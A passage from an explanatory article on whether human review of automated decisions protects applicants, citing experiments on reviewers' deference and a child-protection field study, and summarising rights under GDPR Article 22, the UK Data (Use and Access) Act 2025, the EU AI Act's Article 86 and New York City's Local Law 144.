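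A bank's reviewer could fail in the same way. She knows that the software sends her only uncertain cases, and may treat that uncertainty as evidence against the applicants. A human would then make the decision, but not independently of the software. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which putting a human in the loop made people more willing to use an automated system but made its decisions less accurate.

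Reviewers do better in some settings. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection, where staff decided, with or without an algorithm's help, which families to investigate. Staff who used the algorithm treated different groups more equally than staff who worked without it. The researchers estimate that staff using the algorithm also treated families more equally, by race, ethnicity, gender and economic status, than the algorithm would have on its own.

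The value of human review to an applicant depends on whether the reviewer has time, extra information and the authority to disagree. A bank that adds a reviewer without these might reassure its customers while still refusing the same people.

### Rights in current law

European law already gives people some of these remedies. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the rule at issue in the SCHUFA case, restricts fully automated decisions. When the law allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, that person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to change the outcome.

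The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosens the British version of this rule. It allows organisations to make most significant decisions by computer alone, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about the decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It covers many decisions based on high-risk AI systems, including those used for hiring, credit and public benefits, even if a person made the final decision. People who believe such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right was originally due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk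 systems, on which this right depends.

The AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but this duty falls on the organisations involved and does not by itself entitle applicants to request anything. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have an independent auditor check their automated hiring tools for bias. Job seekers in the experiment by Wang and colleagues valued this protection least. Employers must also tell candidates how to request an alternative process, but they don't have to provide one.
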